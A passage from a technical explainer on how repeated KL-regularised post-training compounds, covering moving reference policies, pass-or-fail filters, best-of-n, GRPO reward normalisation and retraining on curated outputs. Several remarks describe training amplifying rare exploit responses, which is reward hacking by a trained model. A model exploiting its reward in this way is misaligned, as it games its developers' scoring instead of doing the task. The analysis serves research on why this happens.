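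Theorists now most often call this method policy mirror descent. An ordinary gradient step chooses the next point by maximising a linear approximation to the objective minus a penalty on the squared distance from the current point. Mirror descent allows other measures of distance. For a single prompt, the average reward is linear in the responses' probabilities, so the approximation is exact. With KL divergence as the measure of distance, one step maximises average reward minus β times the divergence from the current policy, which is one round of moving-prior iteration.

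In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) group this update with earlier methods that limit how far each step moves a policy, including conservative policy iteration (2002) and TRPO (2015). They credit Neu and colleagues (2017) with interpreting several such methods, including an exact version of TRPO, as mirror descent. They study how the amount of training required depends on the base model. Earlier convergence results often left out this dependence by assuming that every response was equally likely at the start.

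### How much reward remains to be gained

Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a base model by its coverage, how readily it generates the best responses. For each prompt, let p be the base policy's probability of giving a response with the highest available reward. Then 1/p is the average number of attempts needed to see one. C_base is the average of 1/p over all prompts, so a smaller number means better coverage. (It has nothing to do with response type C, although in the example type C determines its value, which is 10,000.)

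They prove that after k exact rounds

highest possible average reward − current average reward ≤ β · log(C_base) / k

The proof follows the probability of a top-scoring response from round to round. For a single prompt, call this probability pₖ after k rounds, and let r* be the highest reward. One round multiplies pₖ by exp(r*/β) and divides it by that round's normalising constant. The best value of reward minus penalty is β times the logarithm of that constant, as the derivation of the one-shot target showed. Substituting this and rearranging gives

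β · log( pₖ₊₁ / pₖ ) = ( r* − average reward after round k+1 ) + β · KL(πₖ₊₁‖πₖ)

The divergence can't be negative, so the logarithm of the top responses' probability must rise in every round by at least the remaining reward gap divided by β. The probability can't exceed 1, so the total rise over k rounds is at most log(1/p). The average reward never falls, so the latest gap is the smallest, and k times that gap is at most β · log(1/p). Averaging over prompts gives the bound, because the average of log(1/p) is no larger than log(C_base).

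That last step can make the bound much looser. If the base model produces a top response half the time on one prompt and once in 10,000 attempts on another, C_base is 5,001 and its logarithm is 8.5, while the logarithms of 2 and 10,000 average only 5.0. Huang and colleagues also state the tighter bound, which uses the average of the logarithms.

Even for a single prompt, the bound is usually loose. In the A, B, C example at β = 1, it guarantees a gap below 0.1 after 93 rounds, but the actual gap is that small after 17. At round 5 the bound is 1.84, which is uninformative because the rewards span only 1.5.

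Making the best responses a thousand times rarer adds only about 6.9 to log(C_base), so an exact procedure can recover even very rare responses, including exploits, in a moderate number of rounds.

A single exact reweighting of the base policy at temperature β/k gives the same policy as k exact reweightings at temperature β and satisfies the same bound, so the bound is not evidence that a moving reference is better than a fixed one. Huang and colleagues' case for moving the reference depends on training being inexact, because several mild reweightings can be easier to carry out than one severe one.

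When there is a clear gap between the highest reward and the next highest, the final approach is much faster than 1/k. Shu and colleagues show that the probability of anything other than a top response is then at most

((1 − p)/p) · exp(−k·γ/β)

where γ is the size of that gap. For the example γ is 0.5. By round 30 this limit is 0.3%, and the actual probability of a response other than C is about 0.03%.

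### The limit

As the number of rounds grows, the policy converges to the base policy restricted to the highest-reward responses. To see why, divide every product π0(y)·exp(a·r(y)) by exp(a·r*), which doesn't change the proportions. A top response is left with its base probability π0(y), whatever the value of a. Every other response has a factor exp(−a·(r* − r(y))), which shrinks toward zero. Rescaling the top responses' base probabilities to sum to 1 gives the limit:

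π∞(y) = π0(y)/p for a top-scoring response, and 0 for any other

No finite number of rounds reaches this policy exactly, although the other responses soon become too rare to matter in practice.

If several responses tie for the highest reward, the limit includes all of them in the same proportions as the base model. For instance, if a checker gives algebraic and geometric solutions the same score, their fifteen-to-one ratio is unchanged after any number of exact rounds. With a pass-or-fail reward, the limit is the distribution produced by sampling from the base model and discarding the failures, so the correct answers keep all their variety.

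The tie must be exact, though. Suppose the scorer gives geometric solutions 1.01 and algebraic ones 1. At β = 1 the difference has little effect in the first few dozen rounds, and geometric solutions outnumber algebraic ones only after about 271 rounds, compared with 27 at β = 0.1. In the limit the algebraic solutions disappear. Consistently scoring longer answers or a certain format slightly higher has the same effect, since any difference in reward eventually determines which responses remain.

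If two responses have different rewards and the base policy can produce the higher-scoring one, repeated reweighting eventually makes that response dominate the other. Their relative probabilities under the base policy affect only how many rounds this takes.

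## Filters, raw rewards and best-of-n: which rules compound

The formula for k rounds carries over to other ways of weighting responses. Suppose each response has a weight w(y) that stays the same from round to round. An exact round multiplies the current policy by w(y) and rescales, so k rounds give

πₖ(y) ∝ π0(y) · w(y)ᵏ

Exponential weighting is the case w = exp(r/β). A rule with fixed weights compounds unless all its nonzero weights are equal, because raising unequal weights to a power changes their proportions. Other rules, such as picking the best of several responses, have weights that depend on the current policy and need separate calculations.

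### Pass-or-fail filters

A fixed filter gives a weight of 1 to responses that pass and 0 to those that fail. Both numbers equal their own powers. If the base policy passes with probability p, one exact round gives

π₁(y) = π0(y)/p if y passes, and 0 otherwise

Filtering once gives the base policy conditioned on passing. In the second round every response passes, so all the weights are equal and the policy doesn't change. In the A, B, C example, a filter that keeps scores of 1 or more gives B 99.9% and C 0.1%, whether the developers run it once or a hundred times.

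Shu and colleagues list STaR and ReST among the methods that train toward this kind of filtered distribution. These loops often still improve after the first round, because finite samples and imperfect fitting leave that round short of its target.

The argument assumes a fixed filter. If the developers raise the minimum score between rounds, as in ReST, exact rounds give the base policy conditioned on the highest minimum so far, regardless of the number of rounds. With a relative cutoff, the selection compounds. Keeping the top quarter of the current model's outputs in each round leaves the top quarter of the base distribution after one round, the top sixteenth after two, and the top 1/1,024 after five.

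Random errors in the checker also make a filter compound. Suppose a language-model judge evaluates every sample afresh, approving correct answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time. These approval rates act as the weights, so the odds of a correct answer triple each round, and a pass rate of 1% becomes 71% after five rounds. The judge's stylistic biases compound too. If it approves one style of correct answer 95% of the time and another 90%, the ratio of the first style to the second grows about 15-fold over fifty rounds.

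Exponential weights on a pass-or-fail reward approach the filter's result gradually. A pass has weight e^(1/β) and a fail has weight 1. After k rounds, the passing responses have a combined product of p·e^(k/β) and the failing ones have 1 − p, so the pass rate is

pₖ = p·e^(k/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(k/β))

With p = 0.01 and β = 1, the pass rate is 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. The filter reaches 100% in one round. With a pass/fail reward, the extra rounds remove only failures.

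### Raw rewards and expectation-maximization

If the reward itself is the weight, k exact rounds give π0·rᵏ. Since rᵏ equals exp(k·log r), this is moving-prior iteration with log r as the reward and β = 1. It is the same as the filter when rewards are only 0 and 1, but it compounds when rewards are graded. In the example, A disappears in the first round because its reward is zero. C's probability relative to B's grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, and C overtakes B in round 18.

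Raw weights depend on the ratio of two rewards rather than their difference, so the zero point of the scale matters, as it did in the two-response example. If 1 is added to every score, C does not overtake until round 31, whereas doubling every score has no effect.

Raw-reward weighting is much older than language-model training. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied a procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989. They mapped it onto expectation-maximization to prove that, under certain conditions, it is guaranteed to increase the average reward, even when it changes the parameters by a large amount.

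The argument starts from the average reward J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y), with all rewards positive. For any distribution q over responses, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

log J(π) ≥ Σ q(y) · log( π(y)·r(y) / q(y) )

The expectation step sets q proportional to πₖ·r, which makes the two sides equal at the current policy. The maximization step then chooses the new π that maximizes the right-hand side, which is fine-tuning with raw rewards as weights. The right-hand side can't fall in this step, and the left-hand side is never below it, so the average reward can't fall either. With unlimited samples, this holds even for a model that can't fit q exactly. With exponential weights, the same argument shows that the average of exp(r/β) can't fall, but an imperfectly fitted model can raise that average while its average reward falls.

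*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) applied the idea to robot arms. Its algorithm fits motor commands by regression, giving more weight to commands with higher rewards. A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure eight in about two hours of real-time training. In practice, the algorithm weighted each command by an exponential that falls with its cost, rather than by its raw reward, and re-estimated the steepness after each round. In a small test problem, this adaptive weighting sped up convergence by a factor of four. If each round of such a scheme were exact, the successive steepness values would add up, as in moving-prior iteration with a changing β.

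Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that the raw-reward version reaches the best policy under idealised conditions, which had been an open question. They treat tasks with many successive actions. Each round multiplies an action's probability by the total reward expected after taking it, then divides by the average of that total over actions. With a single response per prompt, this gives a factor of rᵏ after k rounds. In longer tasks, the expected totals rise as later actions improve, so the result is a product of changing factors.

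The proof assumes positive rewards, a starting policy that gives every action nonzero probability, and an exact update with no neural network approximating the policy. Under these assumptions, the expected reward never falls, and it rises wherever the current actions differ in value. The gap to the optimum shrinks at least geometrically if the numbers of states and actions are finite, but it can shrink more slowly with continuous actions. The "global optimum" maximizes the given reward, so in the A, B, C example it is a model that always produces C.

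Štrupl and colleagues also correct Peters and Schaal's claim that a suitable increasing transformation of the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The claim can fail when scores are random. Suppose one response always scores 1, while another scores 0 or 1.8 with equal probability, for an average of 0.9. Raw weights favor the first response. Exponential weights at β = 1 average 2.72 for the first and 3.52 for the second, so the second's odds relative to the first grow by about 30% per round, or 13-fold over ten rounds. Applying exponential weights to a noisy judge's scores therefore rewards inconsistent scores as well as high ones.

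### Repeated best-of-n

In best-of-n, the model writes n responses to a prompt and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model to imitate this selection, so that one response from it is as good as the best of n from the original. They note that taking the best of n responses from a best-of-n policy gives the same distribution as taking the best of n² from the original.

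We can use quantiles to show how best-of-n compounds. A response's quantile is the fraction of base-policy responses that score no higher than it does. If rewards are continuous, so that ties never occur, the quantiles of base-policy responses are uniform between 0 and 1, and each response has probability u of falling below quantile u. The best of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. If the next round samples from this best-of-n policy, the probability becomes (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u to the power n². After k rounds the power is nᵏ. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same reduction to uniform random numbers and also assumes that no two responses have equal rewards.

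Five exact rounds of best-of-4 therefore equal one round of best-of-1,024. Each round requires four samples per training example, rather than 1,024.

Differentiating uᴺ gives the density ratio of best-of-N to the base policy, N·u^(N−1). The average of log u under best-of-N is −1/N, so the divergence is

KL(best-of-N‖π0) = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 0.64 for N = 4 and about 5.9 for N = 1,024. Each round is 0.64 from its own reference, so five rounds add up to only 3.2.

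Sessa and colleagues also relate best-of-N to the KL-penalised objective. The density ratio is N·exp((N − 1)·log u), so best-of-N is the one-shot target for a reward of log u at β = 1/(N − 1). For that reward, repeated best-of-4 accumulates a tilt of 3 after one round, 15 after two and 1,023 after five. Each round adds more than the last because it ranks responses against the current model's outputs, which are already better than the base model's, whereas exponential weights on a fixed reward add the same amount every round.

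The table shows the share of response C in the running example under exact rounds of each rule.

| Rounds | Filter, score of 1 or more | Raw reward | Exponential, β = 1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.22% | 0.12% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.75% | 1.1% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 5.5% | 13% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 0.10% | 77% | 96% | almost 100% |

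Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it more robust to reward hacking, partly because log u penalises the worst responses far more than it favours the best. Using only the ranking would help if a scorer occasionally gave far too high a mark, but not if C in the example were an exploit, because C takes over just as fast with a reward of 1.001 as with 1.5.

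The way best-of-n breaks ties affects what compounds. With a pass-or-fail reward and an initial pass rate of p, the failure rate after k rounds is (1 − p)^(nᵏ), so five rounds of best-of-4 raise a pass rate of 1% to over 99.99%. Almost every comparison is then a tie. If the code breaks ties at random, further rounds have almost no effect. If it always prefers the shorter answer, length becomes part of the ranking and compounds like any other difference in reward.

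Sessa and colleagues tested repeated selection on news summarisation. Models trained to match best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 from a fixed reference stopped improving, and those with a smaller n stopped sooner. Models that used best-of-2 or best-of-4 and updated the reference every 1,000 steps kept gaining reward. At the same divergence from the starting model, the two groups scored about the same, as expected if both move along the same curve. Google DeepMind trained its Gemma 1.1 models with a best-of-2 version whose reference moved gradually.

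### Retraining on what users choose

A similar loop can run without any developer intending it. Image generators often show a user several pictures, the user picks one, and the chosen pictures end up in datasets that train later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyze this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that the user sees K samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r measures how much users like the sample. The next generator trains only on the picked samples.

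As K grows without limit, one round multiplies the current policy by exp(r), so t rounds match the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1/t. A small K weakens the effect, because no sample's probability can rise by a factor of K or more in one round. Suppose 1% of samples have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. One round raises that 1% share to 1.9% when K = 4, compared with 2.7% when K is unlimited.

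By the main theorem, the model converges to the initial distribution restricted to the highest-reward samples, for any K of at least two. This is the same limit as for exact exponential rounds. The theorem assumes that preferences stay fixed, that rewards have an upper bound, that the initial model gives the highest-reward samples a positive probability, and that each new model fits its training distribution perfectly. Each round raises the average of exp(r) by an amount that depends on the variance of exp(r), which shrinks to zero.

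Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the result with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round their model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. They also rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose. Although this reward didn't target a particular class, the class proportions became steadily more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

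Mixing in reference data prevents the collapse. If each round trains on one part reference data to λ parts curated data, every sample keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of its reference probability after any number of rounds. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the divergence from the reference also stays below −log(1 − λ(K − 1)) if λ is less than 1/(K − 1). With K = 4, this condition requires curated data to make up less than a quarter of the mixture. In their experiment with λ = ½, the class proportions stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

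Later work relaxes the assumption that preferences are honest and unchanging. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data doesn't protect the loop from people who deliberately choose bad samples. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' tastes change in response to the model, which can change where the process settles.

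### Dividing rewards by their spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt and rescales their rewards. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Only the division changes the target, and it has the same effect as replacing β with β·σ.

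As a model's responses become more alike in reward, σ falls and the pull toward the better ones strengthens. In a group of 16 with fifteen B responses and one C, the raw difference in reward is 0.5 and σ is 0.12, so the rescaled difference is 4.1. At β = 1, an exact round with these values would multiply the odds of C against B by about 60, compared with 1.65 for the unscaled reward. If C scored 1.001, σ would shrink in proportion and the rescaled difference would still be 4.1, so a trivial difference in score would have the same effect as a large one. Normalisation therefore removes the natural slowdown near convergence.

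For a pass-or-fail reward, the rescaled difference between passing and failing is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current pass rate. This difference is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. Groups whose responses all pass or all fail have no spread in reward, so they provide no signal.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out what follows when the reference policy stays fixed. Let p_ref be the reference's pass rate. Each exact round sets the odds of passing to

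pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp( 1 / (β·√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε)) )

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The reference odds stay the same, but the exponent depends on the previous round's pass rate. The policy can therefore keep changing for several rounds even though its reference never moves. If it settles, it does so at a fixed point, a pass rate that the equation maps to itself. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is above p_ref.

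The next table applies the equation with β = 5 and a base pass rate of 20%, and compares the results with two loops that use the latest policy as the reference.

| Round | Fixed reference, normalised | Moving reference, plain reward | Moving reference, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 23.4% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 27.2% | 39.0% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 40.5% | 68.4% |
| 10 | 28.1% | 64.9% | 97.8% |

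Normalisation makes the target sharper when the reference is fixed, but the process still stops. If the reference moves, normalisation adds to the compounding, and the odds of passing grow by a factor of about 1.5 per round near the middle of the range and about 2.5 in the tenth round.

The fixed-reference process doesn't always converge. Mroueh shows that it converges to a fixed point if it starts nearby and β exceeds a threshold that depends on that point, and there can be more than one fixed point. At β = 5 and a base pass rate of 0.1%, the pass rate jumps to about 35%, drops to 0.15% and then rises to 14%. It swings because each update starts from the reference's 0.1% and applies a rescaled reward that is very large if the previous policy rarely passed and small if it passed often.

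Mroueh trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on grade-school mathematics problems with β = 0.1. Its success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. On individual questions, some success rates climbed quickly to 100%, some oscillated, and those that began at zero hardly moved. These patterns resemble the theory, but the average success rate fits it less well. At β = 0.1, the equation gives a fixed point of practically 100% for any question that the reference model solves even once in a million attempts. The measured average was far lower, although these were test questions and the model had made only one pass through the training set. The derivation also leaves out clipping, the limit that GRPO normally places on how much one update can gain from changing a response's probability.

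## Which case a given training loop follows

Real training loops often penalise divergence from the base policy and also limit how far each update moves from the latest policy. Suppose each round looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r] − τ·KL(π‖π0) − λ·KL(π‖πₖ)

where E[r] is the average reward, τ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the base policy, and λ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the latest one. With τ = 0, this is moving-prior iteration at β = λ. With λ = 0, every round reweights the base policy at β = τ.

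Apart from a constant, the two penalties add up to (τ + λ)·KL(π‖m), where m is a blend of the two policies:

m(y) ∝ π0(y)^(τ/(τ+λ)) · πₖ(y)^(λ/(τ+λ))

The one-shot formula therefore applies, with m as the reference policy and τ + λ as the temperature. The base policy has an accumulated tilt of 0 and πₖ has a tilt of aₖ, so the blend has a tilt of λ·aₖ/(τ + λ). The new round adds 1/(τ + λ), which gives

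aₖ₊₁ = (λ·aₖ + 1) / (τ + λ)

When τ is above zero, the solution is

aₖ = (1/τ) · (1 − (λ/(τ+λ))ᵏ)

which settles at 1/τ whatever the value of λ. Once the policy stops changing, πₖ₊₁ equals πₖ and the second penalty is zero, so only the base penalty matters. λ determines how many rounds this takes. When τ is zero, each round adds 1/λ and the tilt is k/λ, which has no limit.

Two methods use this double penalty explicitly. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) penalises divergence from both a model fine-tuned on example responses and the previous policy. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) derives the same kind of blend for multi-turn conversations. If its penalty coefficient is 0.1 and its learning rate is 1, then τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9. Both methods replace the reward with an estimate of future reward that changes with the policy, so the recursion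 is exact only when each response has a fixed reward.

The next table compares a loop with τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, for which aₖ = 10·(1 − 0.9ᵏ), with a loop that has no base penalty and λ = 1. It also shows the share of C, the rare top-scoring response in the running example.

| Round | Tilt, τ = 0.1 | Tilt, τ = 0 | Share of C, τ = 0.1 | Share of C, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
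| 2 | 1.90 | 2 | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 4.10 | 5 | 0.67% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 6.51 | 10 | 2.5% | 13% |
| 20 | 8.78 | 20 | 7.5% | 96% |
| 50 | 9.95 | 50 | 12.6% | almost 100% |

The two loops are nearly identical for the first two rounds, and a developer could not tell them apart from the reward curve alone. By round 20, one model gives C in 1 of 13 responses, while the other gives C almost every time.

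Penalised reinforcement learning resembles this recursion with a very large λ, because each gradient step changes the policy only slightly. With τ = 0.1 and λ = 99.9, the tilt is 0.95 after 100 steps, 6.3 after 1,000 and 10 after 10,000. Without the base penalty and with λ = 100, the tilt would be 1, 10 and 100 at the same points. A fixed reference therefore makes little difference to a short run, where the tilt depends largely on the number of steps.

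### Resets, averages and entropy bonuses

A reference reset replaces the reference with the latest policy and restarts the recursion from that policy. If developers train until the policy stops changing before each reset, each period adds 1/τ to the tilt. Four periods at τ = 0.1 therefore give a tilt of 40, whether each lasts a hundred gradient steps or ten thousand.

If the periods between replacements are too short for the policy to settle, their length also affects the tilt. With τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, twenty rounds give a tilt of 8.8 if the reference never changes, 13.0 if developers replace it every ten rounds, 16.4 if every five, and 20 if every round. For a fixed number of rounds, more frequent replacement produces a larger tilt, although each additional replacement adds less.

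A slowly averaged reference gives a smoother version. Suppose that after every round developers move the reference's log-probabilities a fraction ω of the way toward those of the new policy, and then rescale. The new policy's tilt is always 1/β above the reference's, so the reference gains ω/β per round and

aₖ = (1 + (k − 1)·ω) / β

With β = 1 and ω = 0.01, the tilt is about 2 after 100 rounds and 11 after 1,000. Averaging slows the growth a hundredfold, but the tilt still grows without limit.

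The tilt would have a limit if each new reference blended the latest policy with the base policy instead of with the previous reference. That blend is m from the double-penalty formula, and if the latest policy makes up a fraction ω of it, the tilt settles at 1/(β·(1 − ω)). A description such as "the reference is a running average" therefore leaves out the important detail of whether the base policy enters the average once or at every update.

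Developers usually average the network's parameters rather than its log-probabilities. The two are equivalent for softmax linear policies, a simplified type of model in Huang and colleagues' theory, because these models' log-probabilities before rescaling are linear in the parameters. For a full neural network, the equivalence is only approximate and gets worse as the two sets of parameters move apart. Averaging the probabilities takes the policy off the curve, but the odds still shift toward higher-scoring responses in every round.

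An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random, also limits the tilt but does not preserve the base policy. Replacing the base penalty with an entropy bonus of strength τ gives the same recursion for the tilt, but the exponent on π0 is multiplied by λ/(τ + λ) each round and shrinks toward zero. In the limit, the policy is proportional to exp(r/τ) alone. This would be disastrous for a language model, because nearly all strings are nonsense and the base policy made them unlikely.

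The same mathematics is useful in control engineering, where there may be no base policy worth preserving. A controller for an unfamiliar machine must vary its commands at random to learn how the machine responds. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR*, show that this random variation dies out when the policy is repeatedly improved against its current version, because each repetition increases the policy's precision. They prevent this by raising the current policy to a power below 1 before using it as the reference, which is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus. When the machine is known, the expected cost then converges to its optimum, and the variation never falls below a minimum proportional to the strength of the penalty.

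### Finding the reference in the loss function

In weighted fine-tuning, the policy that generates the responses is the round's prior unless the example weights correct for it. STaR and ReST-EM sample from the latest policy without this correction, so their prior moves each round. With a fixed pass-or-fail filter, however, later rounds change nothing if the first round fits the filtered distribution exactly. If the data come from the latest policy, that policy is still the prior even when fine-tuning restarts from the base model.

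In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the reference is the policy that the penalty keeps the trained policy close to, whichever policy generates the data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes its reward from a reward model, usually keeps the reference fixed. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often the model that developers had already fine-tuned on example responses. That model is the base policy here, because reward-weighted training starts from it. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), continually updates the policy that generates the data while the reference stays fixed.

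The printed coefficient may still differ from the effective temperature. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also uses a fixed reference, but multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the divergence by β. Its effective temperature at convergence is β/(1 − β), so a coefficient of 0.5 gives a temperature of 1.

Some developers adjust the coefficient β during training. According to Lambert, the first project to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, changing it by at most 2% each time. The reference stayed fixed, and the target divergence determined the tilt. In the running example, a target of 0.41 would hold the tilt near 2, wherever β started.

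A third family of methods fits the logarithm of the one-shot formula directly:

β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = r(y) − c

where c is the same for all responses to one prompt. The methods adjust π to make the two sides as nearly equal as possible, usually by least squares. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves that any source of responses leads to the same target, as long as it covers every possible response and the model can represent that target. The policy in the denominator is therefore the reference, and the sampler affects only where the fit is checked most often.

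Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, keeps the base policy in this denominator. Online DPO draws fresh pairs from the latest policy but still compares with the base policy, so its target stays fixed. Huang and colleagues compare a squared-error version of online DPO with an on-policy version of REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward between two responses. Both draw the same pairs and fit the same reward differences, and they differ only in the denominator, which holds the base policy in online DPO and the latest policy in REBEL. So exact rounds of online DPO stop at 1/β, while exact rounds of REBEL compound.

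By the same test, Huang and colleagues place A*-PO and Soft Policy Optimization (SPO) with the fixed-reference methods. The name "iterative DPO" does not indicate whether the reference moves, because "iterative" usually refers to collecting new data. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extends iterative DPO to models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. It defines the best policy relative to a reference, as ordinary DPO does, and a new batch of solutions compounds the tilt only if the reference changes too. Trust Region DPO, which Ackermann and colleagues describe as DPO with reference resets, does change the reference.

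### Samplers that are several versions old

Models that use tools may need minutes to finish one task, so developers often let many copies generate data while training continues. A response may then come from a checkpoint that is several updates old. Zhang's KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO) stores the probability this checkpoint gave to each token and uses the checkpoint as the reference for the responses it generated. This also handles a smaller mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model, which compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters.

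Training on old data slows the compounding. If every response comes from a checkpoint d updates old, and each update reaches its target exactly, the new tilt is 1/β more than that checkpoint's tilt, so the tilt grows by an average of 1/((d + 1)·β) per update. With a lag of seven updates, the tilt grows one-eighth as fast as with no lag, but it still grows without limit unless the sampler stops changing.

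This calculation treats a whole response as one choice. Zhang prefers a version that works token by token, because it can learn from a single response per prompt and needs no estimate of c. Improving each token separately does not generally give the same policy as improving the whole response. The reference moves in both versions, but k/β is exact only for whole responses.

### Moving references in reasoning models

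DeepSeek-AI used a moving reference in GRPO before it trained DeepSeek-R1. The iterative version in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) has three nested loops. The outer loop sets the reference to the current policy. The middle loop repeatedly copies the current policy as the sampler, generates a group of responses to each question and scores them. The inner loop updates the policy on those responses. At the end of each outer iteration, the developers also train the reward model further, partly on older data, so the policy's exponent adds up the scores of successive reward models.

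DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training replaced the reference every 400 steps and used a KL coefficient of 0.001. DeepSeek-AI kept both settings for the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. The replacements followed this schedule whether or not the policy had settled. ProRL, a method for longer training runs, instead replaces the reference when progress stalls, according to Ackermann and colleagues, who use a fixed schedule in their own work. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains ProRL's resets as a response to a penalty that comes to dominate the objective after a few hundred steps. Based on the recursion, progress may stall because the policy has come close to the optimum for its reference. A reset then gives the policy a new optimum with a higher tilt.

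The Kimi models are harder to classify because accounts of them appear to conflict. Huang and colleagues count Kimi K1.5 and K2 among the moving-reference methods. Lambert writes that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping the penalty for stability. The first two descriptions can both be true of K2. Its loss contains the log-ratio between the new policy and the policy that generated the latest data. This makes the data-generating policy the reference, so K2 needs no separate penalty or reference model.

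Kimi's objective also replaces the constant c with the average reward, which is lower than the correct value. Huang and colleagues show that this adds a further penalty for moving away from the latest policy, so a round can fall short of its target even with unlimited data. The tilt therefore grows more slowly, but the policy is still not tied to the base.

### When the code penalises a different divergence

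GRPO's KL penalty, as both DeepSeek papers write it, differs from the one in the one-shot formula in a way that matters for rare responses. For each sampled response or token, the code computes

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

Averaged over samples from π, this equals KL(π‖π_ref), as intended, but the gradient the code computes is not the gradient of that divergence. The code treats the samples as given when it differentiates, which leaves out the effect of a policy change on which responses are generated. The survey gives the resulting coefficient on the gradient of log π as β·(π_ref/π − 1), for both GRPO and ProRL. Averaged over fresh samples from π, this is the gradient for ordinary fine-tuning on responses from the reference, so the update reduces KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

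If we treat each response as one unit and leave aside clipping and GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the policy at which such training comes to rest is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where c is a constant, above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the A, B, C example at β = 1, with the base policy as reference, A gets 60%, B 20% and C 20%. The one-shot target gives C only 0.04%. The reversed divergence costs almost nothing when the policy promotes something the reference rarely produces. The low base probability of an exploit is then little protection once training has found the exploit.

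The reversed penalty changes the probabilities of common responses less. With a pass-or-fail reward and a coefficient of 0.001, the intended penalty would multiply the odds of passing by e¹⁰⁰⁰ in one completed period. If the reference already passes fairly often, the reversed penalty would divide the failure rate by about a thousand. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a much smaller improvement than even the reversed penalty would produce. Over 26 periods, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The competition problems were not training problems, but the gap suggests that 400 steps per period were too few for the policy to settle, and that the length of training affected the result more than the penalty did.

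*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the penalty estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the sampler's. Differentiating this product accounts for the change in sampling, which restores the intended penalty. Replacing the reference compounds the tilt with either estimate, but the tilt follows the exponential formula only with the corrected estimate.

### Clipping without a KL penalty

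Other recent recipes besides GLM-5 also have no KL term. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, is a common starting point. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) gives the DAPO objective without a KL penalty and says the omission is meant to encourage exploration. Ackermann and colleagues note the same choice in GLM-4.5 and the 2025 Olmo report, and Lambert notes it in TMax, a 2026 system for terminal commands. In TMax's trials, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the developers set it to zero.

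These methods still limit each update, usually by clipping. Let ρ be a token's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Let A be the advantage, a measure of how much better the response scored than others in its group. The objective uses

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. When A is positive, raising ρ above 1 + ε gains nothing more, and when A is negative, lowering it below 1 − ε gains nothing more. DAPO allows different values of ε at the two ends.

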